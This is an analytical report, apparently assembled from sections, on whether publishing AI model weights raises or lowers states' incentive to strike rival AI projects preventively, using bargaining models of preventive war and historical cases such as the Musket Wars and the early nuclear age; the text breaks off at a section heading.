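# Does open release of AI model weights raise or lower the incentive to strike preventively?

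## What is a preventive strike, and what does releasing model weights give away?

A preventive strike is an attack that a state makes to stop a future shift in power, when it does not expect an imminent attack from the other side. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Both matter in the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced AI. Some strategists now discuss attacking a rival's AI projects before they succeed, while companies in both countries release open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by months. Little has been published on how open release affects the incentive to strike, so most claims about the connection are inferences from international relations theory on preventive war and AI-policy research on open release.

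### Prevention and preemption

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Levy traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their state is losing military power and potential relative to a rising adversary, and to their fear of the consequences. Germany in 1914 is a standard example. Levy writes elsewhere that its leaders wanted war to block Russia's rising power. They were worried about how strong they expected Russia to be a few years later.

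In a preemptive strike, by contrast, the attacker believes that the other side is about to attack, and wants the advantage of moving first. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and Israeli leaders had come to expect war. Historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. According to Levy, preemptors do not want war but feel that they have no choice, whereas preventers want a war soon to avoid a worse one later. Preemptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not, as Karl Mueller notes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

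An unfinished AI model threatens nobody this week, so an attack on the project that is building it would nearly always be preventive.

### What counts as a strike

Preventive strikes, as discussed here, range from quiet tampering to full war. Mueller counts as a preventive attack any use of armed force, or of related means such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict. This definition is deliberately looser than the usual one for preventive war. The targets might be data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, or the people who build and fund them. The means include long-range missiles, hacking, assassination, coercive threats, and sabotage, from explosive to barely noticeable.

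Most of this range already appears in policy proposals. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole AI dominance. The sabotage would begin with covert interference in training runs and could extend to physical damage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* grants that the idea is compelling but argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

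Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew more attention in late summer 2026. Stokes recommended that the United States rehearse how and when it would intervene to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes this as a call to start preparing drills. According to a Taiwanese news account, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Stokes later discussed options at an online event that ranged from diplomacy, intelligence work and cyber operations to bombing the Chinese data centres that train and run AGI. Stokes conceded that such options could lead to full war between the two countries. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, replied that China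 should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and hit back at targets on American soil.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune (2026) reported that this was generally believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict, and described outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. The attack shows that data centres can be hit, but it was not preventive. Iran was responding to American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* recounts, and the Iranian agency Fars justified targeting the Bahrain site on the grounds that such centres were supporting enemy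 military and intelligence work at the time.

Attacks differ greatly in their downsides for the attacker and in how easily it can deny them. Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and that crippling so large an industry by force would take more than a few small strikes. A state that hacks a training run or corrupts an engineer may hope to avoid being identified. Attacks below some threshold carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side knows exactly where that threshold lies. Attacks small enough to hide probably achieve less. But Mueller adds that when an attack has almost no downside, a state has little incentive to refrain, even if the chance of success is tiny.

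So the incentive to strike has to be assessed separately for each kind of attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that destroying a rival's AI project by bombing would bring the attacker a benefit of 10 and an expected harm from retaliation of 8, while a cyberattack that merely delays the project would bring a benefit of 3 and an expected harm of 1. Both attacks are worthwhile. Now suppose that someone publishes a comparable model, and that this halves the benefit of either attack. The benefit of bombing falls to 5, which is less than the expected harm, but the cyberattack is still worthwhile because its benefit is 1.5. Conversely, a new danger too small to justify a war might be enough to justify sabotage.

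### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that a state would choose war over a bargain. The commitment problem is one explanation. Suppose one of two rival states will soon be much stronger. It could offer to treat its rival later as it does today if the rival leaves it alone now, and both would prefer that deal to fighting. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The rival can foresee this and may decide that fighting now, at today's odds, is better than the peace it would get later. This can happen even if neither state is bloodthirsty or misinformed and the rising state makes its offer sincerely.

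*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to AI that far surpasses human ability. On this account, a state cannot accept a rival having such a system mainly because the rival might use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep doing so. If the rival could guarantee restraint and share the economic gains, the state would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war, but no one has found a way to make the guarantee credible.

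The severity of the problem depends on the size of the coming power shift, meaning the change in each side's chance of winning a war and so in what each can demand in peace. Levy makes the strength of the preventive motive depend on a state's expectations about how fast it will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and its chances of victory. Mueller accordingly thinks that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI matter more for stability than the actual pace. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, similarly summarizes a RAND study as finding that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The political scientist James Fearon, however, argues in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a state with well-protected nuclear forces, because no AI could make a disarming first strike reliable.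 If leaders agreed with Fearon, the commitment problem would shrink whether or not anyone released model weights.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), separates two motives that matter for open release. A state might strike to keep sole possession of AGI (monopoly preservation) or to stop a rival from gaining it (monopoly prevention). After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The abstract of the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still gives war a low probability but compares the two motives for "preventive attacks", which can include cheaper and less visible acts than war.

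### What a download contains

Weights are the numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. A download contains these numbers, usually with enough description of the model's structure for ordinary software to run it. Anyone who has the files can use the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also train it a little further on new data to change what it does, which is called fine-tuning.

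A developer that releases a model's weights still keeps much of what it used to build the model. Many releases that developers advertise as "open" omit the training data or the full code, as Özcan and colleagues explain, and without those nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. The developer also keeps its unpublished methods, its chips and its engineers. The recipient therefore needs its own source of inference compute, the computing power to run a trained model, and needs far more of it to run a million copies than to run one.

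The recipient therefore gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing, but not the means to develop the next model. This is an important limit on how far a release shifts the balance of power, though Özcan and colleagues do not draw that inference. A state worried about its position in five years cares about the models its rival will have then, and receiving today's weights closes only the current gap. The limit could weaken with AGI, which Mueller defines as AI capable of autonomous self-improvement, because the weights of such a system would also give the recipient some of the engineers' ability to develop better models.

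Developers cannot recall released weights, because people copy the files and pass them on. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness but concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model after discovering a dangerous capability in it, and that users can remove a model's refusals, sometimes trivially. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. Governments have little more control than developers. An essay in Palladium calls a complete ban on open-weight models close to impossible because anyone can get them over the internet, although a state could press large companies to avoid them.

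### The two claims

One view is that release lowers the pressure to strike. If Burdette and Demelash are right about the motives, a capability that everyone can download gives states little reason to fight, because the leader has no monopoly to defend and the laggard already has the technology it feared. Stokes's recommendations give this some support. 蕃新聞 reports that, besides rehearsing intervention, Stokes wants the United States ready to reverse-engineer or otherwise obtain the technology if China gets to AGI first. Published weights would supply part of that technology in advance. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind American AI and put it to better use, in which case attacking would defeat its purpose. Free weights make following easier. Release also partly addresses the commitment problem, because a developer cannot take back published weights the way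 it could break a promise to share later, though publication doesn't commit it to anything about its next model.

The opposing view is that release raises the pressure to strike because it gives more people dangerous capabilities. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, expects the larger physical danger from AGI to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to weapons of mass destruction. He adds that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the dangers of today's most capable models to arrive eventually in open models on consumer hardware unless somebody intervenes, and sees this as eroding the state's monopoly on violence. A government that feared this might want to stop a release, or to disable whoever was using the model.

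Fearon and Leicht, however, are writing about terrorism, crime and the control of AI. This report extends their arguments to attacks by one state on another, which wider access would not necessarily cause. Fearon thinks a shared fear of this sort could instead bring rivals together, as it once brought Washington and Moscow together against the spread of nuclear weapons, though monitoring would be much harder.

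The two claims can both be true, since they concern different fears and often different attackers. Which one matters more depends first on who releases the model. A leader that publishes its best model chooses to give up its own advantage, while a follower that publishes takes away someone else's. The Palladium essay treats Chinese open models as an economic attack of the second kind, which could destroy American labs' incentive to invest and end the United States' military lead. One company's decision to keep its model closed also doesn't stop another from releasing a comparable one. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, the web edition of the Brussels study, notes that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible aid to building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

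How far the released weights lag behind the frontier matters as much. Weights that match the best closed model could end a monopoly, while weights two generations old leave it intact but still help a novice with a pathogen or a cyberattack. CFG thought in 2025 that the United States might encourage open release below some threshold of capability and guard the most advanced models as national security assets. By this reasoning, such a policy would do little to calm a rival who feared a monopoly.

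Timing also matters, and formal models of arms diffusion represent it as the chance per period that a state without a weapon acquires one. Before publication, the weights sit on a few machines in places that an attacker may be able to find, and a strike could delay or prevent the release. Afterwards, there are copies on several continents, and bombing cannot undo the release. A state that fears wider access therefore has its strongest reason to strike just before a release, and if the date is announced, it knows how long it has. Publication removes that reason, but an attacker could still target the data centres that run the model at scale and those that are training its successor.

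## When does the spread of a new weapon lead to war?

Most formal work on preventive war goes back to James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon imagines two people who can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. States that could go to war are in the same position, and the commitment problem is one reason they may still fail to agree on a split.

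Fearon works out how large the coming power shift has to be. Suppose the rising state would win a war with probability p1 today and with a higher probability, p2, from the next period onwards. The most it can give up today is everything in dispute, for one period. Once it is stronger it will demand as much as the declining state would rather concede than fight over. The declining state therefore attacks today if

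δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, measures patience. A benefit one period from now is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today. Roughly, the declining state attacks if it is about to lose a lot of power relative to its cost of war.

In this model, the declining state fights even though it does not expect its rival to attack later. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. The United States had no reason to expect Iraq to invade it, but Iraq would have had a lot of bargaining leverage if it had dominated the oil market. By the same logic, a government could want to strike a rival's AI project even if it did not believe the rival would ever use AI to attack it.

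Fearon also mentions that, to avoid war, a rising state may do better to give away or limit some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they gained territory, by letting their neighbours make compensating gains. If the rising state itself published model weights, the release would be a concession of this kind, though it would share only the strength that comes from the weights.

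Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, identified a common mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and wars over strategic territory. Bargaining fails when a state's power grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the part of the stakes left over after each side gets what it could win by fighting. If the states are patient and war would destroy a fraction d of the stakes, the rising state's chance of victory has to jump by more than d/(1 − d) for bargaining to fail. That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, and no jump is big enough if it would destroy half. Speed matters because the threshold applies to each period separately. When war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, a 40-point rise in one period leads to war, but the same rise spread evenly over four periods need not.

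Powell describes another way war can start, even if the balance of power doesn't shift. If deterring a rival means paying for a large military indefinitely, a state may prefer to fight once and save the expense. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, because Fearon and Powell assume that the winner gets its way for good. The objection has some force for AI, because a state that lost a data centre would still have its engineers and could build another. *Hedging for Better Bets* questions the assumption that the declining state knows the rising state's aims conflict with its own. In its model the declining state is unsure, and limited containment makes the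 rising state's cooperative behaviour more informative about its aims. A rational state then starts a preventive war only if it knows that the rising state's aims are incompatible with its own.

### When only one state has the weapon

The models above assume that everyone knows when power will shift. States seldom know when a rival will master a new technology, so *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) makes the timing random. Two states, A and B, bargain over a stream of benefits worth 1 per period. In each round one state makes an offer, and the other accepts it, rejects it peacefully or goes to war. War ends the bargaining, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. War also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB in that period and every later one.

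A's chance of winning a war depends on who has the new technology. It is p00 if neither state has it, p10 if only A does, p01 if only B does, and p11 if both do. Being the only state with the technology is always an advantage, so p10 is the highest of the four and p01 the lowest. But p00 and p11 can differ, because a new weapon may cancel an advantage one state already had. For example, a large army matters less once both states have nuclear weapons.

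Suppose A already has the technology. After each peaceful round, B acquires it with probability λ, the diffusion rate. Bas and Coe assume B's chance is at least as high as it was before A succeeded, because B now knows the technology works and can try to steal it.

They solve the model backwards. Once both states have the technology, nothing remains that could shift the balance, so the states agree on a division that reflects p11 and never fight. Before that, A has to choose. If it attacks, it can expect p10 − cA per period. If it stays at peace, the best B can do is to let A have everything until B acquires the technology. After that B will use its new strength to demand more, and A will keep p11 + cB per period, the largest share that B would rather concede than fight over. Comparing the two, A attacks if

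p10 − cA + (δ/(1 − δ))λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + (δ/(1 − δ))λ(cA + cB)

The first term on the left is A's return from fighting now, and the 1 on the right is the most B can give A per period in the meantime. The 1 is always larger, because A cannot win more than everything and loses something by fighting, so A would never attack if B had no chance of catching up.

The other terms cover later periods. The factor δ/(1 − δ) adds these up, discounted for delay, and equals 9 when δ is 0.9. On the left it multiplies λ(p10 − p11), the chance per period that A loses its advantage times the size of the loss. On the right it multiplies λ(cA + cB), which reflects the war costs that the two states avoid by staying at peace. B's costs are included because A starts the later bargaining holding everything in dispute and has to concede only enough to make B indifferent to fighting, so A gets the whole benefit of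 avoiding them.

Rearranging the condition shows when war is impossible:

(δ/(1 − δ))λ((p10 − p11) − (cA + cB)) > 1 − (p10 − cA)

The right-hand side is positive, so the left-hand side must be positive too, which requires p10 − p11 to exceed cA + cB. If A's advantage is smaller than the two states' combined cost of war, A lets B catch up, even if B is certain to do so next period. An advantage only slightly larger than the combined cost is not enough either, because the excess, weighted by λ and by the length of the future, has to make up for what A gives up by fighting when it could have had everything peacefully.

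This example uses invented numbers, with δ = 0.9, p10 = 0.9, and war costs of 0.1 for each side. If p11 is 0.5, the condition becomes 0.8 + 3.6λ > 1 + 1.8λ, so A attacks when λ exceeds about 0.11. The table covers different values for how much B gains by catching up.

| A's chance of winning once both have the technology (p11) | Advantage A would lose | Advantage minus total war cost | A attacks if λ exceeds |
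|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | about 0.11 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | about 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.05 | never |

At a diffusion rate of 0.11, B would take nine periods on average to acquire the technology, and at 0.44 a little over two. So when a lot of power is at stake, even a fairly distant loss of the monopoly can justify a war. The costs of war matter just as much. If each side's cost in the first row rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the threshold would rise from 0.11 to about 0.28, and if each side's cost were 0.2, A would never attack.

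Bas and Coe do not discuss AI, but their condition implies that the prospect of an open release and the release itself can have opposite effects. Suppose A, in the first row, stays at peace because it thinks that B's chance of catching up, λ, is 5 percent per period. If A then learns that somebody will probably publish an equivalent model soon, λ rises above the threshold and war becomes attractive. After publication, if B can use the model, both states have the technology and neither has this reason to fight. In the third row, the prospect of release makes no difference, however likely release is.

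### When the other side is getting closer

A weapons programme's chance of success, λ, usually rises as the programme progresses, so Bas and Coe also consider a λ that increases each period up to some maximum. If A's advantage exceeds the total cost of war, A's case for attacking grows stronger every period until λ stops rising. Early on, A prefers to put off the costs of war, at the risk that B will get lucky and succeed before A acts.

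This risk can be large. In the second row of the table, A attacks once λ passes 0.44. If B's chance of success is 10 percent in the first period, then 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, A waits four periods and attacks in the fifth. The chance that B still lacks the technology by then is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30 percent, so B will probably catch up without a war. With the same chances in the first row, where more power is at stake, A attacks in the second period and runs only a 10 percent risk of being too late.

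Bas and Coe point out that when B acquires the technology in peace, A may have been waiting for a better moment to attack, and had not necessarily accepted the acquisition or decided that war would do it more harm than good. They suggest that this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949.

B has good reason to hide its progress. If A can see everything, it can wait until B is on the verge of success, when λ is effectively 1 and the case for attacking is strongest. If A can see nothing, it has to spread its guesses about when B will succeed over many periods, and the probability it assigns to any one period may never be high enough to justify war. But if B's progress is slow, B may want to let inspectors in to show that A has no need to hurry.

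A public release date for an AI model puts the leader in the position of the state that can see everything.

### When neither state has it yet

One might expect the greatest danger to come when one state has a new weapon and the other doesn't. Bas and Coe find that war can break out earlier, while both are still without it. What matters at this point is the expected shift in the balance of power over the next period:

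Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00)

Here λA and λB are each state's chances of acquiring the technology next period. The first term covers the case in which only A gets it, the second the case in which only B does, and the third the case in which both do. If Δp is negative, the balance is likely to move against A, which attacks if

p00 − cA − (δ/(1 − δ))Δp > 1 + δS

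S is what A can expect to gain from peace, beyond the value of fighting, if it holds off now and the technology arrives. A stage that ends in war adds nothing to S. If A thinks that whoever gets the weapon first will attack the other, S is smaller and A has more reason to fight now. Levy and others had long argued that fear of a later war encourages preventive attack, but earlier bargaining models did not produce this result because in them power always shifted towards the same state.

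In one of Bas and Coe's examples, state A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today. A has a 1 percent chance of acquiring the technology in each period, and state B has a 25 percent chance. If B alone gets it, A's chance of winning falls to 10 percent. With the same δ and costs as before, the expected shift is about 12 percentage points against A, and A attacks immediately. If either state acquired the technology before the other, however, there would be no war.

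Suppose instead that the technology reaches both states at the same moment, as published weights could. Neither state can now get it alone, so the first two terms of the formula disappear. If the release is certain to come next period, λA and λB are both 1, and all that remains is

Δp = p11 − p00

Bas and Coe do not discuss simultaneous acquisition, but its effect follows from their equation. In their example, p11 is 0.7 and p00 is 0.6, so simultaneous acquisition turns an expected loss of 12 points for A into a gain of 10. A no longer has a reason to attack, and neither does B, because its loss is smaller than the total cost of war.

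Simultaneous acquisition can still lead to war if the new technology would cancel a large existing advantage. Because neither state gets the technology first, the condition for war has the same form as the one for a monopolist, with p00 in place of p10. For example, a state might have a 90 percent chance of winning today because of its conventional forces, but only a 50 percent chance once both sides have the technology. With war costs of 0.1 for each side, it would attack if the chance of release exceeded about 11 percent per period. Equal access is therefore reassuring only if it leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged. States with equal access may also differ in how well they can use a model, which is another reason for p11 to differ from p00.

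All of this assumes that states know what the technology will do. Bas and Coe argue that uncertainty about its effects makes war less likely before anyone has it. Most new technologies have a modest effect on the balance of power, so states will expect the same of an unfamiliar one. By this logic, a government with no firm view of AGI's military effects would have little reason to attack preventively, while one convinced they would be decisive would have much more.

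Bas and Coe's main model also contains only one new technology, which is why peace is permanent once both states have it. But AI developers keep producing better models. A variant in Bas and Coe's appendix comes closer to this, with some chance each period that a new technology will arrive and change the balance of power at random. An unusually strong state knows its advantage will probably not last, and may attack while it can. Using computer simulations, they find that more frequent new technologies narrow the range of balances at which both states keep the peace. Higher war costs widen that range. In this variant, publishing an AI model would remove one temporary advantage, but the next frontier model could create another.

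### What each side can see

In the 2012 model, the state that lacks the technology does not choose whether to pursue it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, make this a decision. They note that most large and rapid power shifts result from military investment, which a state can decide against, and not from economic growth that happens anyway. If a state's rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it, and there is peace. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists, so it could attack a state that was not arming.

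Secrecy makes war more likely in Debs and Monteiro's model but less likely in Bas and Coe's, where it protects the state that is catching up. The two results are compatible because the models involve different secrets. In Debs and Monteiro's, the secret is whether a state has decided to arm, and a rival that learns of the decision in time can still deter it. Bas and Coe assume that everyone knows about the programme and that only war can stop it, so a rival with better information mainly learns when success is near.

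The American and Chinese AI efforts resemble Bas and Coe's case more closely, because both countries are openly developing advanced AI and neither has to guess whether the other is trying. They can still hide how far they have got. An open release reveals some of this, because anyone can test the model and establish a minimum for what its developer can do. It reveals much less about models the developer has not released.

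*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can see a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. It may misjudge the timing, and either be surprised by the programme's success or start a "mistaken" war against a programme that was further from success than it believed. Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most historical encounters between would-be nuclear states and their potential attackers.

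In an online appendix, Bas and Coe model a weapons programme as two stages, only the second of which can produce a weapon. The watching state occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. Each period without such news raises its estimate of the chance that the programme is in the second stage. How high the estimate goes depends on which stage is harder to complete. Suppose a programme has a 30 percent chance per period of reaching the second stage and, once there, a 10 percent chance per period of producing a weapon. If the watching state starts out certain that the programme is in the first stage, their formula gives an estimate of 28 percent after one period without news, 47 percent after two and 60 percent after three, and the estimate keeps rising towards certainty. If the two chances are swapped, the estimate never exceeds 26 percent, because a programme that had reached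 the second stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, and everyone would know.

A state can therefore become suspicious enough to attack although it has learned nothing new about its rival. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring, or slowing the rival's programme down, may encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes from their work that the same measure, including sabotage, can discourage one would-be nuclear state and encourage another, so governments have to judge it case by case.

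### What the 2012 model leaves out

Bas and Coe left limited attacks out of the 2012 model for simplicity. Such an attack would temporarily reduce B's chance of acquiring the technology without ending the contest between the two states. It would presumably be less destructive than a war, but A might have to repeat it. Bas and Coe say that states would resort to limited attacks for the same reasons they go to war, and would choose whichever was more cost-effective. Leaving them out is reasonable when explaining why states fight at all, but it is a serious gap for AI, where sabotage that takes few resources may be worthwhile even when a war is not.

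Bas and Coe also assume that the states have no control over whether the technology spreads. They defend this assumption for their historical cases by arguing that the weapons were well worth acquiring and that the states could not monitor each other well enough to enforce an arms-control agreement. But an open release is a choice, and in their model a state that alone had the technology would never choose to share it, because sole possession always gets it a better bargain. Because the model treats each state as a single actor, it leaves out companies, which publish weights for commercial and other reasons of their own. It also leaves out the possibility that a government could protect its monopoly by stopping a company at home instead of attacking a rival abroad.

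The model also leaves out third parties. It has only two states, and technology reaches them from elsewhere. No third state can publish a rival version or take advantage of two others exhausted by war, and no terrorist group can acquire the weapon.

Bas and Coe conclude that competition between great powers can cause wars elsewhere by spreading new weapons to weaker states. They advise a powerful state that supplies arms to change its deliveries slowly, to conceal coming changes as far as possible, and to match what the other side's supplier provides. An open release conflicts with the advice to change deliveries slowly, because the files reach everyone at once. It comes closer to matching supplies, because both sides can download the same model, but a state with plenty of inference compute will get more out of it than a neighbour with little.

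## What happened when earlier weapons spread?

Bas and Coe illustrate their 2012 model with a war over guns in New Zealand and two episodes from the early nuclear age. Because they picked these cases to illustrate the model, a good fit is weak evidence for it on its own. Later attacks on nuclear programmes give a wider sample, and several achieved less than the attackers had hoped.

### The Musket Wars

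In the early nineteenth century, European traders and whalers began regularly visiting the northern coast of New Zealand, and the Māori tribes there bought muskets from them. These tribes then raided others further south that had no guns. Earlier fighting between tribes had been occasional and local, mostly in summer, and many clashes killed few people. The Musket Wars, as the new fighting became known, lasted almost 30 years and by some estimates reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Tribes without muskets faced destruction, slavery or flight.

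For the moment, the northern tribes had less to fear from their neighbours than ever before. Bas and Coe argue that the tribes attacked because they knew this would not last. European ships would look for trade elsewhere along the coast, and once a ship had landed, nobody could stop the nearest tribe from buying guns. So the diffusion rate was high and the coming power shift was large. War was also easier for the attackers because muskets let them fight from a distance and potatoes, another European import, kept well enough to feed raiders on long journeys.

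This explanation rests mainly on who attacked whom, but the raiders had other reasons to fight, such as revenge for old defeats. The historian Angela Ballara, in *Taua* (2003), treats the wars largely as a continuation of older Māori warfare. On that view, muskets explain the scale of the killing better than they explain the decision to fight.

The fighting gradually died out in the late 1830s, by which time muskets had reached most of the country. The model predicts this, but Christianity was spreading at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the even distribution of muskets contributed. If it did contribute, the case gives some support to open release, though not every state can run a large AI model, whereas anyone could learn to fire a musket.

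### The end of the American nuclear monopoly

In a private note from June 1946, which Bas and Coe quote, President Harry Truman proposed stockpiling atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time. Senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. They broadly agreed that a Soviet bomb would end a substantial American advantage, make the weakness of American conventional forces in Europe more dangerous, and expose the United States to surprise attack. Yet the United States did not try to stop the Soviet Union by force, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

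Some historians think that war would have been too difficult and dangerous. The United States had demobilised most of its military, and Soviet forces could have retaliated in Europe. The United States also had too few bombs and delivery systems to cover the Soviet targets, and knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to attack that alone. George Quester and Scott Silverstone reply that this does not explain why the United States was so unprepared. When it did rearm, after the Soviet nuclear test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it needed just two years. Quester and Silverstone give more weight to moral restraint. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and American leaders believed the public would not support it.

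Bas and Coe add a third explanation, that American leaders misjudged the speed of the Soviet programme. In the middle and late 1940s, the intelligence agencies' consensus was that the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. Other influential analysts expected it much later. They had very little information about the programme and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some also believed, wrongly, that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Leaders who thought a Soviet bomb was years away could put off both a preventive war and the expense of preparing for one.

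The evidence does not settle the matter. Bas and Coe acknowledge that one would expect a lack of preparation and a readiness to voice moral qualms both from leaders who had ruled out preventive war and from leaders who were waiting to see how things developed. The historian Michael Gordin considers military unreadiness the most important factor, though he too thinks the long estimates discouraged an attack. By 1952 the United States had rearmed and the Soviet arsenal was still far smaller than its own, yet it did not attack, which is hard to explain by timing alone. War weariness may also have mattered. If Soviet leaders expected it to fade, they had a reason to hurry.

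The power shift that Washington feared came. Before it had the bomb, the Soviet Union was careful not to provoke the United States into war. Once it had deployed nuclear weapons, it became much more aggressive, and in 1950 it approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South.

If Bas and Coe are right, American ignorance helped to keep the peace. The Soviet Union tried hard to hide its progress, and it had reason to think that the Americans underestimated that progress. The American government would expect slow progress if it didn't know about the Soviet spying, and also if it did know, because it could then feed the spies false information.

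### The Six-Day War

Israel's attack on Egypt's air force in June 1967 is usually described as preemptive. Some historians now think Israel attacked partly because it feared that Egypt was about to launch a preventive strike on Israel's nuclear programme.

Shlomo Aronson argues that Israel interpreted Egypt's troop movements into Sinai as the prelude to an attack on its nuclear programme. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez say that the Soviet Union was determined to stop Israel from getting the bomb, flew reconnaissance missions over its nuclear facilities, and gave Egypt false information about Israeli war preparations to make the crisis worse. Avner Cohen says that Israel feared losing American support if it pursued the bomb openly. Many of these claims are controversial. Historians including Roland Popp and Guy Laron offer other accounts, and Bas and Coe decline to judge between them.

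Bas and Coe show why such a fear would have made sense. Both countries had nuclear weapons programmes. Egypt might have gained more than Israel from being the region's only nuclear power, but Israel's programme was much closer to success. An Israeli bomb was therefore far more likely, and the expected shift in power was strongly against Egypt. The danger was greatest while neither country had nuclear weapons. Once Israel had them, it did not seriously consider attacking Egypt's programme. Egypt, short of money and outside help, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and stopped pursuing the bomb.

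If this account is right, one state's preventive motive can cause a war even when the other state attacks first. A government that expected a rival to attack its AI data centres might likewise attack the rival's missiles or hackers first. Historians would probably call that preemption, so counting only preventive attacks may understate how much conflict the fear of a power shift causes.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

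In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force but no attack on nuclear facilities followed, or if a government asked another country to help attack a third. They also counted cases in which leaders or cabinet-level officials argued for strikes in private, either among themselves or with foreign officials who were also considering them.

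Few governments attacked a rival's nuclear programme. American officials considered striking China's programme before the country's first nuclear test in 1964, and North Korea's in 1994, but the United States attacked neither. Most of the attacks that did occur took place during wars with other causes. In the Second World War, the Allies attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991. These wartime attacks provide little evidence about how often a nuclear programme starts a war.

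Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. States were willing to accept serious consequences when they thought a particular country's bomb would be a major threat to them.

Publishing an AI model doesn't change a rival's government, history or interests, though it may change how much the rival gains from its own AI project. The United States would have reason to see China as threatening on all three counts, including history, since the two fought each other in Korea. A major limit of the comparison is that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China can both retaliate with them.

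### Osirak and the invasion of Iraq

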